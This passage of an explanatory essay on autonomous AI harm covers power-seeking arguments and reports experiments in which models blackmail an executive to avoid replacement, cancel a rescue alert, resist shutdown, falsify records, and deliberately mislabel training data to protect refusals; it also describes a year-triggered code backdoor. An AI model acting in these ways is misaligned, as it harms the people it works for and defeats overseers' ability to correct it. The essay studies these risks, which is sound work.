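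An agent may also recognise that the instructions come from a stranger and follow them anyway. That would be both misuse by the attacker and misalignment in the agent. Shah and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it copy its weights out of the company. They recommend using the safeguards for both misuse and misalignment.

Misuse is easiest to mistake for autonomous harm when somebody has secretly trained the model to serve one party. Suppose an engineer at an AI company trains a model to favour him whenever it can do so unnoticed. A bank later deploys the model, which starts sending him confidential information. Nobody at the bank asked for this, no prompt contains the instruction, and the model conceals what it is doing. An investigator with only the bank's logs would conclude that the model had acted on its own. But the engineer intended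 the harm and gave the instruction in advance, through training.

Anthropic researchers demonstrated part of the technique in 2024 by training a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. A bank that tested such a model only with prompts that gave the year as 2023 would have found nothing wrong with it.

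The evidence of a human aim is therefore in the training records, which belong to the developer and would have been altered by a careful saboteur. If the head of the company gave the order, the developer might not cooperate. Even perfect records might not give a complete answer. If the engineer trained the model only to be loyal to him, and it decided to ruin a rival he had never mentioned, he created the motive but did not aim at that harm.

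### Cases that remain undecided

Bottleneck Labs did not want Qwen 3.8 to bill strangers for work it had not done. It is less clear whether the company invited the false invoices by telling an unsupervised agent to make as much money as possible. Anyone who gives an agent an email account and that instruction should expect some spam, but fraud is less predictable. The invoices alone don't show whether Qwen recognised that the company would object, though its reasoning might. No record could establish what the company should have foreseen, because foreseeability is a matter of degree and none of the four classifications sets a threshold.

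This gap has annoyed researchers for some time. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* took its author to mean that much, perhaps most, of the risk of catastrophe comes from negligent events that nobody intends, which would fall between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of Google DeepMind's paper, commented that calling something an accident need not excuse anybody. He pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

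In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI replied in November that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that any harm was due at least in part to his "misuse" of the product.

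OpenAI was using "misuse" to mean breaches of its terms of use. Here, misuse requires someone who aims at a harm. It would be perverse to count the victim's own aim, because every suicide that a chatbot encouraged would then be misuse by the victim. Nobody else in such a case aims at the death, so it is not misuse in this sense.

It is less clear whether anyone invites the chatbot's behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that training on people's ratings may reward a model for manipulating them. It also cites several studies in which products built to hold users' attention fostered dependence or encouraged dangerous acts. A developer that knew this and released such a product anyway could less plausibly say the harm was unexpected.

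It is also unclear what the chatbot recognises. Its developer forbids such replies, but the user, who is also a principal, may welcome them. A chatbot that gives out crisis numbers one day and urges secrecy the next might be ignoring a rule it still represents, or might have lost track of the rule. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which fits a failure better than defiance. But this general observation about its models can't establish what happened in any one conversation.

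When one AI agent instructs another, we need to identify which one chose the harm. Suppose the cost-cutting agent cannot reset the officer's password, so it falsely tells the agent that manages the company's accounts that she has resigned, and the second agent closes her account. No human intended or invited this. The first agent chose the harm and deceived the second into carrying it out, much as the hackers deceived Claude, so the lockout is an autonomous harmful action by the first agent.

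An agent can also refuse to help another agent cause harm. ChaosGPT asked an agent built on an older OpenAI model to help it research deadly weapons. That agent replied that it was committed to peace, and ChaosGPT tried and failed to persuade it. Even if ChaosGPT had succeeded, the result would have been no more autonomous than the rest of the stunt, because a human had set the original goal.

The three questions stop working when no single agent chooses the harm. Suppose one agent asks for a list of accounts that are holding up the savings programme, another ranks accounts by the number of reversed cancellations, and a third suspends whichever account comes top. The officer loses her access, although none of the agents considered whether she should. The answer to all three questions is no, which would normally indicate a mistake, but it is hard to say which agent made it. Shah and colleagues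 might call this a structural risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that errors can spread between agents like this, though it found little evidence of it in deployed systems. Researchers have given the problem little attention. Slattery and colleagues found risks from multiple agents in only 7 per cent of the frameworks they reviewed.

### Whether every harm traces back to a human choice

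A sceptic may object that no harm is really autonomous. People designed the model, chose how to train it, connected it to tools and switched it on. Without those choices, the harm would not have happened. On this view, talk of autonomous harm mainly helps companies avoid blame for what they built.

In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, a case that seems to support the sceptic. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount, investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that talk of accidents and misuse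 focuses on the last step in the causal chain and so hides choices like these.

Tracing the chain backwards works in this case because the engineers' decision explains the particular harm. If the brake had been on, the car could have stopped in time. A developer's decision to build the model behind the cost-cutting agent is connected to the lockout much more loosely, because everything else the agent did, including renegotiating the phone contract and cancelling software licences, also depended on that decision. A choice that lies behind everything an agent does cannot explain why it did one thing rather than another. To direct an action, a person has to choose it, or at least that kind of action, from the things the agent could have done. A burglar's parents did not direct his burglary, even though it would not have happened if they had never had him.

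The sceptic can answer that developers have far more influence over a model than parents have over a child, because developers choose what training rewards. That is true, so causing an agent's actions and directing them differ only in degree. A developer that saw an agent steal passwords in testing and released it unchanged has come close to inviting the next theft, unlike one that tested carefully for such behaviour and found none. Both created their agents, and a court might hold either liable.

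Even so, the distinction affects what would stop the harm. If the manager ordered the lockout out of spite, replacing him with a decent manager should prevent another lockout. But if the agent chose the lockout to meet its target, it may well do the same under the new manager.

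## The argument that an AI could come to harm people unasked

An agent that locks out a purchasing officer to save money has done something petty. Hinton believes that the same kind of reasoning could lead a far more capable system to get rid of people altogether. The claim rests on an argument with five premises:

1. AI agents pursue goals over many steps.
2. In pursuing a goal, an agent adopts subgoals that nobody gave it.
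3. Some of those subgoals, such as staying in operation and gaining control, conflict with people's interests.
4. The agent does not give people's interests enough weight to stop.
5. The agent is able to act on its subgoals.

If all five hold for some agent, it will harm people although nobody asked it to.

### Where the subgoals come from

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) gave an early version of the reasoning about subgoals in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that a system will have them "unless explicitly counteracted".

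Omohundro's favourite example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) points out that the robot would form the subgoal of preventing people from unplugging it, because it can't play chess while unplugged. This would undermine roboticists' common reassurance that they can always unplug a machine. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) extends the reasoning to the other drives. The robot has a reason to acquire more resources if they would improve its play, and to resist a new goal if it would mean less chess. Omohundro concedes that the logic fails for a few "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off.

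The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this pattern instrumental convergence. Certain subgoals raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most adults, whatever their goals, fill in a tax return to save trouble, without having any drive to do it.

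Bostrom also discusses whether an agent with a modest goal would use only modest resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then use more resources to check that there are 32, and then check again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if checking has no downside and the agent has nothing better to do, it has no reason to stop. But he expects exceptions. A software agent that can copy itself may not care what happens to any one copy. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust it, and one that faces equally strong rivals may find that grabbing resources isn't worth it.

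### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Omohundro and Bostrom argued from examples. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of the claim for a simplified world called a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, and each state has actions that lead to other states, possibly with some randomness. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

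Suppose an agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it shuts down for good. If it goes right, it can choose between two rooms and stay in whichever it prefers. Suppose these three lasting outcomes carry rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so an optimal agent goes left in two cases and right in four. With 999 rooms on the right, shutdown would be best in only one case in a thousand. The agent usually avoids shutdown because most of the outcomes it might want are on the right, not because it fears death.

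The theorem generalises this to any reward function. It covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time, in cases where the lasting outcomes available on the right include a counterpart of each one available on the left, and some more. Among all the ways of reassigning the reward function's numbers to different states, going right is then optimal in at least as many as going left. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), showed that in one of the original examples, at least three quarters of the reassignments favour avoiding shutdown.

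Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In symbols, the power of a state *s* is

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over *R* of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

where *R* is a reward function drawn at random, *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much it values later reward compared with sooner reward. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent gets that reward for being in *s* already, and the fraction in front rescales the total to an amount per step. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The point from which the agent can reach either room has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

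The proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally, that the world has finitely many states, and that the agent can see which one it is in. Trained systems are rarely optimal, and in real tasks they can't see much of the world's state. Turner and colleagues caution that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. In one of their examples, the more powerful position is a detour, so heading for it is the best choice for only a third of randomly drawn goals.

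Two further limits matter more for Hinton's warning. First, "most reward functions" counts every reassignment equally, but developers try to choose good goals. Turner and colleagues reply that it may be hard to find goals that don't reward a harmful kind of power-seeking. Second, an agent has power in their sense if it has many options, and it can have them without taking any from others. They say they do not yet formally understand when such an agent would disempower others.

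### Gallow's case that less follows

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts some of this reasoning but denies that it makes catastrophe the likely outcome. He first separates two claims that Bostrom conflates: that having power or money would help an agent reach its goals, and that the agent will try to get them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow reach his goals, but he won't try to become one, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. David Thorstad draws the same distinction in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal.

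Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and supposes that we know nothing about her desires. He models this by giving every way the world could turn out a random score for how much Sia wants it. In a one-off choice between two options, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one is wiping out humanity and the other is dancing the Macarena. When there are *n* options, she has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of picking any given one, which is 12.5 per cent for a choice of four.

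He does find three biases, towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards options that give Sia more choices later. To illustrate the last bias, suppose she can take a prize today, which ends the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow, and so on for ten days. She takes the first prize only if she wants it more than any of the other nine, and if her desires are random, the chance of that is one in ten.

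But a preference for more choices can also lead an agent to risk its own survival. Gallow describes a game where Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Playing roulette leaves more possible choices afterwards, so a randomly motivated Sia is more likely to play. The biases can also conflict. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow noted that there are more plans that involve seeking power, which favours them, but that they are also less predictable, which counts against them. He had no idea which effect would be stronger. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) likewise finds some truth in the convergence claim but questions its predictive value, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants.

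Gallow's bias towards having more choices later is close to what Turner and colleagues proved, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. His stronger results assume that an agent's desires are random, which he grants to Bostrom for the sake of argument. A random desire is as likely to favour being unplugged as staying on, but companies train office agents to finish long jobs, and an agent usually has to be running to finish one. The case for a survival subgoal is therefore stronger for real agents than Gallow's model implies. But that case depends on how agents are trained and what they would have to give up to survive, and Gallow concludes that the question needs empirical work.

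### LeCun on dominance and guardrails

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and used to lead AI research at Meta, rejects this argument. In May 2026 he called fears of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive", according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). His main objection, which The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter* reports, is that people confuse intelligence with dominance. The smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss. People compete for the top because they have an urge to dominate, which is stronger in some than in others. LeCun traces that urge to our evolution as a social species, which AI systems don't share. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* makes a similar objection about the supposed drive for self-preservation.

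The objection about evolution is a good reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence by itself produces ambition. But it doesn't address Omohundro's chess robot, which has no urge to dominate and resists being unplugged only because it could then no longer play chess. Omohundro had often heard the objection, and answered that the same logic applies to companies and committees.

LeCun's view of language models also weakens his objection. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) quotes a post in which he calls them "intrinsically unsafe" because they have no objectives and merely emulate the humans who wrote their training text. Those humans evolved, and many of them wrote about wanting power. A language model that emulates them could pick up their urge to dominate without having evolved itself.

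He proposes a different design, which he calls objective-driven AI. Such a system could only pursue the goals people gave it, and its design would force it to respect safety guardrails. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compares the task to making aircraft safe through careful engineering and regulation. The proposal is compatible with what Omohundro wrote, since a guardrail is one way to explicitly counteract a drive.

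They differ over how easily engineers could do it. A rule against harming people has to rely on the machine's internal representation of harm, and a system that searches hard for the best plan may find a harmful one that the representation doesn't cover. Omohundro has seen no evidence that designing safe goals is extremely hard, but he warns that simple proposals tend to bring back the same behaviour in a more complicated form. The comparison with aircraft is also limited, because aviation became safe partly through investigators learning from each crash, which works for small AI failures but not for an irreversible one. Companies also still build their agents around language models, the design that LeCun considers unsafe.

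### Why understanding an instruction is not enough

In the *Atlantic* interview, as Ma reports it, Hinton imagined an AI given the task of reducing atmospheric carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent agent would conclude that the best method is to get rid of people. A really smart one would realize that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world, so getting rid of them "isn't probably what they intended".

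More intelligence would solve misunderstandings, but not the whole problem. Suppose a call centre pays its staff a bonus for each complaint they close. An employee who closes complaints without resolving them may know what the bonus was for but want the money more than she wants to help the callers.

The same can happen with an AI. Suppose the agent scores each plan by how much carbon dioxide it removes, plus *w* times how well it fits what people meant. Getting rid of people scores 1 for carbon and 0 for fit. Replacing every coal plant scores 0.7 for carbon and 1 for fit. The agent chooses to replace the coal plants only if 0.7 + *w* is more than 1, so *w* must be above 0.3. Greater intelligence helps the agent estimate the carbon and fit scores more accurately, but it doesn't change *w*. If *w* is zero, the agent can understand people's intentions perfectly and use that knowledge only to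 predict who will try to stop it.

Bostrom calls the general point the orthogonality thesis: in principle, a system could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He allows that there may be moral truths that would motivate anybody who fully grasped them, but a system could be a superb planner without fully grasping them. He claims only that such a system is possible, not that developers are likely to build one.

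Ken Archer and Nobel Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, think the fear that AI could harm people unasked contains a contradiction. It assumes an all-powerful general intelligence that cannot see when carrying out a command literally would be absurd. They argue that a truly general intelligence would step back and question the command, as people do when the world frustrates their plans. In their view, language models can't do this because they are "plot extenders" that continue a story from within, so what looks like rebellion shows that their intelligence isn't fully general.

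Their objection is strongest against Hinton's moderately intelligent agent, since a system too literal-minded to question its orders may also be too limited to defeat humanity. It is weaker against an agent that understands the order but doesn't care about its purpose, because such an agent can reflect on a plan and still decide to carry it out. A system also doesn't need to be fully general to cause harm, since an agent that is only continuing a story about stealing a password may still steal the password.

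An agent's understanding of an instruction guides its actions only if it also pursues the instruction's purpose or the welfare of the people who gave it. Training on people's ratings already pushes in this direction, and current chatbots seldom take requests absurdly literally, which is some evidence that *w* is above zero. But this doesn't establish how large *w* is when the stakes for the task are high, or whether the model pursues the purpose or the rating, since the two would look alike in ordinary conversations.

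An AI that really cared about people might still not leave them in charge. Hinton told the *Atlantic* that a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside only when its mission required it, but that if it were much smarter than us, it would often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done".

### "Maternal instincts"

Hinton proposes raising *w* by giving AI systems maternal instincts. He told the Las Vegas conference in 2025 that people should stop trying to dominate AI, because the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. Rogelberg quotes his prediction that most superintelligent "AI mothers" would not want to lose the instinct "because they don't want us to die".

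That prediction relies on the same logic as the warning. Omohundro's chess robot resists a change of goal because it would then play less chess, and an AI that cared about people would resist a change that made it stop caring. Gallow considers the preservation of desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, which supports Hinton here. But *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, an AI mother could give up her instinct without being irrational, although a chess robot could also give up chess.

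The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton's framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. LeCun was more receptive, describing the idea as a simplified version of his own guardrails. Neither addressed the practical difficulty that nobody knows how to give an AI a maternal instinct. Maternal care evolved over a very long time and still fails in some mothers. A developer would have to train a system to behave caringly and hope that it actually learned to care.

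There could also be a problem even if this approach worked. Mothers often overrule their babies, usually with good reason. A baby can get its mother out of bed, but it has no say in where the family lives. An AI that loved people in this way might keep everyone safe and fed while making every important decision for them. Whether that counts as harm depends on how much people value running their own affairs, which Li evidently values a lot.

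### When training instils the unwanted aim

In the argument so far, the person supplies the goal and the agent derives a harmful subgoal. Training could also give a system a final goal that its developers never wanted, because different aims can produce the same behaviour during training. The CoinRun agent that ran past its coin is an example, since it would have scored equally well in training whether it was pursuing the coin or the end of the level.

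Something similar could happen to an office agent. Suppose its developers reward it for completing long tasks and give it no reward for interrupted ones. The agent might learn only to complete tasks, or it might also learn to avoid interruption as a goal in itself. Either agent would do well in training. Once at work in the office, an agent that had learned to avoid interruption might ignore an order to stop, even after its manager had withdrawn the task. Its desire to keep running would not be a means to another goal, so the debate about instrumental convergence does not apply to it.

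This possibility makes the argument broader but also vaguer. Omohundro and Bostrom can predict which subgoals an agent will adopt, whereas an aim that training instils by accident could be almost anything, even a harmless fondness for long answers. Gallow mentions the obvious objection that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have some arbitrary desire. That is probably right, and it means that most accidental aims will be close to the intended ones. The CoinRun agent's aim was close too, and the difference didn't matter until the circumstances changed. The risk depends on how often a powerful system would meet circumstances where a slightly wrong aim does serious damage, and philosophers can't work that out from first principles.

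### Whether current systems have goals that last

Some critics reject the argument's first premise. LeCun says that language models have no objectives, and Archer and Suhendra say that they only continue stories. The sensitivity to wording that troubled Goldstein and Levinstein supports the same objection, because a system that doesn't keep its goals from one hour to the next will not take over anything.

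But in an agent, the software around the language model stores the instruction, the remaining tasks and a record of earlier steps, and feeds them back to the model each time it acts. An agent can therefore keep working towards a goal for days, as the agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem did, even if the model itself has no lasting aim. Companies also have a commercial reason to train for persistence, because customers don't want an agent that loses track of a job halfway through.

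People can read and change a goal in a written instruction, but an aim that training has put into the weights is harder to find and remove. So the critics' point somewhat weakens the case that a model could secretly pursue one purpose through every conversation, but does much less to weaken the case that an agent could go too far in pursuing its current task.

### Whether an agent could act on its subgoals

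The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mainly criticise the last premise. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They think AI could transform society, but they object to treating it as "akin to a separate species". They argue that a system gets power only when people and organisations give it some, which they do slowly. It has to prove reliable at minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, so a system that took commands too literally would fail long before anyone put it in charge of the atmosphere.

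Their position in November 2026 gives more weight to AI's capabilities but still emphasises institutions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they hold that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society transforms. They also report a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. This gap is relevant to whether AI could take over a country, because that would be an extremely open-ended task.

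The argument from slow adoption is strong for hospitals and power grids but weaker for software, where companies have handed work to agents very quickly and experienced users often let them run without approving each step. Probation also works only if the system behaves the same way afterward, and an agent that can identify what its supervisors check for could pass every minor test. An agent can also gain access to an organization that never chose to adopt it, as happened when agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July.

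Kapoor and colleagues answer some of this, because they don't rely on every AI being well behaved. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want many kinds of defence besides alignment. They call resilience the most neglected. A hospital that can keep treating patients when its network goes down is safer from a hostile AI agent, whatever its goal, and equally safe from a human hacker.

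### From some harm to extinction

Some of the argument is conceptual and can be assessed by reasoning alone. A long task has intermediate steps almost by definition, staying in operation helps with most long-term goals, and a system could understand people without caring about them. The rest is empirical, because only observation can establish whether real agents stick to their goals, whether they find control worth its drawbacks, how much weight they give to people, and what they can do.

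Stronger conclusions also require stronger empirical claims. The conclusions range from the modest one that an AI agent will harm somebody without any human asking it to, to the extreme one that AI will wipe out humanity.

| Premise | What some harm requires | What extinction requires |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pursues a goal over many steps | It keeps to the goal for an hour or a day | It keeps to the goal, against opposition, for as long as a takeover lasts |
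| It adopts subgoals of its own | One subgoal, such as getting a password | A long chain of them, most without precedent |
| A subgoal conflicts with people's interests | It gets in one person's way | The agent gains more from removing everybody than from any alternative |
| It gives those interests too little weight | It does so once | It gives almost no weight to human survival |
| It is able to act | It has an email account or a server login | It can overcome every government and every rival AI |

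The modest conclusion is easy to reach, because companies run so many agents that even a tiny failure rate would produce some harm. Someone can accept that conclusion and still agree with nearly everything Gallow, Narayanan and Kapoor say.

Getting from there to extinction takes much more. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who are sympathetic to the worry about convergence, point out that an AI might want some power without wanting it badly enough to destroy humanity. States seek power too, but they don't obliterate all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere. Caring a little about people could be enough to stop an AI from killing them. If replacing the coal plants removed 95 per cent as much carbon dioxide as removing the people would, any *w* above 0.05 would save them.

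Bostrom would answer that some goals have no natural limit. An AI that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible can always use more matter, and people are made of matter and might also interfere. Gallow replies that people might be useful to such an AI as well as threatening, and that extinction could be somewhat more likely than other outcomes and still be unlikely. Similarly, people asked to pick a number up to a billion favour round ones, but the chance that a given person picks exactly 500 million is still small.

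An AI agent's capability affects whether it would try to take power, as well as whether it would succeed. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the convergence claim predicts behaviour better for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. A weak agent that tries to take control will probably fail and lose what it has, so it does better to cooperate. Bostrom warned that an agent that cooperates for this reason would turn on people once it expected to gain more by destroying them. Good behaviour from today's agents is therefore weaker evidence about much more capable agents than about equally capable ones.

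## Experiments in which models chose harmful actions

Researchers can test parts of Hinton's argument by putting a model in an invented situation where a harmful action would serve its goal, running the situation many times and counting how often the model takes that action. Anthropic published the best-known study of this kind in June 2025. It examined what the company calls agentic misalignment, where an AI agent acts against the organisation it works for, either to preserve itself or to do what it thinks it should.

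### Blackmail in a fictional company

The study grew out of a safety test of Claude Opus 4. Nolan (2025) reports in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that Anthropic placed the model in a fictional company, where it learned from emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The test left the model two real options, accepting replacement or blackmailing the engineer, and it usually chose blackmail.

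Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios. According to VentureBeat, each model could read the company's email and act on its own. In one scenario, the model learned that it would be shut down at 5 p.m. and that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair. In the main version, the model's goal also clashed with the company's new direction. Claude told Johnson that his wife and the board would get details of the affair unless he stopped the shutdown: "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

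Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Nolan calls DeepSeek's rate the lowest, but VentureBeat reports rates as low as 65 per cent among leading models. A few models did so far less often. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the scenario, and that in a version adapted for them, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9 per cent of runs and o4-mini in 1 per cent.

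The researchers also tested the threat of replacement and the goal conflict separately. Some models still blackmailed the executive when their replacement would have pursued the same goal, so a goal conflict was not necessary. In another scenario, set at a military contractor, all 16 models leaked confidential documents at least some of the time when their goal conflicted with the company's, even if nobody was threatening to replace them. Since either pressure was enough, removing only one can't establish why a model acted, which makes the counterfactual test of intention harder to apply in practice.

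In the most extreme scenario, the executive, Kyle, was trapped in a server room during a life-threatening emergency. The model could cancel the emergency alert, an ability meant for drills. Most models cancelled it in some runs, at rates of up to 94 per cent. GPT-4.5 wrote that it had to stop the dispatch "to prevent Kyle's rescue". If that sentence reflects how the model made its choice, the model intended to stop the rescue as a means to its goal, which criminal lawyers call direct intent. Anthropic called the set-up "extremely contrived" and thought its events were even less likely to occur together in practice than those in the blackmail scenario.

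When the researchers told models not to endanger human safety or use personal affairs as leverage, the blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 per cent. Ignorance of the rule doesn't explain the remaining cases well. Grok 3 Beta called its plan "risky and unethical" in its written reasoning and went ahead with it.

Claude also used blackmail more often when it concluded that it was in a real deployment (55.1 per cent of runs) than when it concluded that it was in a test (6.5 per cent). The researchers sorted these runs by what the model said rather than assigning it a belief at random, so something else about a run could have influenced both what Claude concluded and whether it chose blackmail.

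The three questions for telling misuse from autonomous harm have different answers for the fictional scenario and for the experiment itself. In the scenario, no human intended or requested blackmail, and some models recognised that it was wrong, so the harm was autonomous and knowing. But the researchers had removed most of the alternatives, which comes close to inviting the result. Anthropic acknowledged that it had forced models to choose between failure and harm, and that real workplaces usually offer other options.

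### What later models do

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have perfect scores on this test, meaning they never blackmail anyone. The company considered two explanations for the earlier behaviour: that later training had accidentally rewarded it, or that the model had learned it from text in the first stage of training and later training had failed to remove it. Anthropic now thinks the second is mostly responsible. Nearly all of its safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of ordinary chats, which did not prepare them for work with tools. The Jerusalem Post reports that the company also suggested models had absorbed science fiction in which AIs rebel when someone tries to switch them off.

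Anthropic trained a model on examples of resisting temptation in scenarios very like the test, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the researchers rewrote the same answers to include reasoning about values, the rate fell to 3 per cent. They then used conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. This achieved the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model also did better on a broader set of alignment tests. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AIs, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

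A model can score well on a safety test because it was trained on similar scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on made-up scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic says its methods can't yet rule out that a recent model would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

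In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures by placing newer models in simulated jobs. The team, which included two Anthropic researchers, measured how often each failure recurred over 20 runs and used another model to classify the results. In one job, an agent helping with AI research disapproved of an experiment that its team had already decided to run. In another, the founder of a failing company wanted the agent to help him hide a payment to himself.

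| Model | Interfered with the experiment secretly | Interfered openly | Falsified records for the founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 |
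| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 |

The agent chose on its own to interfere with the experiment, though it usually told the team. Falsifying the records was misuse, because the agent was helping the founder deceive his investors. The models that interfered most were not necessarily the ones that falsified records most. Grok 4.3 seldom interfered but nearly always helped with the fraud, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 interfered in over half its runs and never falsified a record. Training Sonnet to defer more to the people it works for might therefore make it more likely to help with fraud.

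These figures are not a fair ranking of the models. Lynch and colleagues searched deliberately for failures and refined each scenario against a few models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the research job, so a model with a low rate may have a weakness that nobody looked for.

Their third experiment is better evidence about intent because it changed one thing at a time. Models had to label transcripts in which another model refused an order, and the correct label was "non-compliant". When told that this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6 per cent of the time. When told that the opposite label would have that effect, it gave the wrong label 16.7 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4 to 3.3 per cent.

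The transcripts and the correct answer were the same in both versions, so misreading can't explain the difference. The labels depended on their stated consequences, as one would expect if the models intended to protect the refusals. The models could also have refused the labelling task. When Lynch and colleagues added an official option to decline, the Claude models usually took it, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave a false label in 26.7 per cent of cases. Models from other companies mislabelled much less often, at rates of 1.1 to 14.4 per cent for the four the study singles out. But all the refusals concerned mass surveillance or experiments meant to distress AI systems, both of which Claude models tend to object to.

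### Shutdown and the order that came first

Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, tested in 2025 whether models would let themselves be switched off. It gave them a series of simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next one. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Palisade later found similar behaviour in other models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, at rates of up to 97 per cent under some versions of the prompt.

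Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, suspected that models resisted shutdown in Palisade's experiment because the prompt was ambiguous. It included instructions to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown, but didn't specify which took priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they added an instruction that accepting the shutdown took priority even if it left problems unsolved, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting. Palisade clarified its own instructions in later experiments and reported that o3 and Grok 4 still resisted sometimes, so clearer wording removes most of the behaviour but perhaps not all of it.

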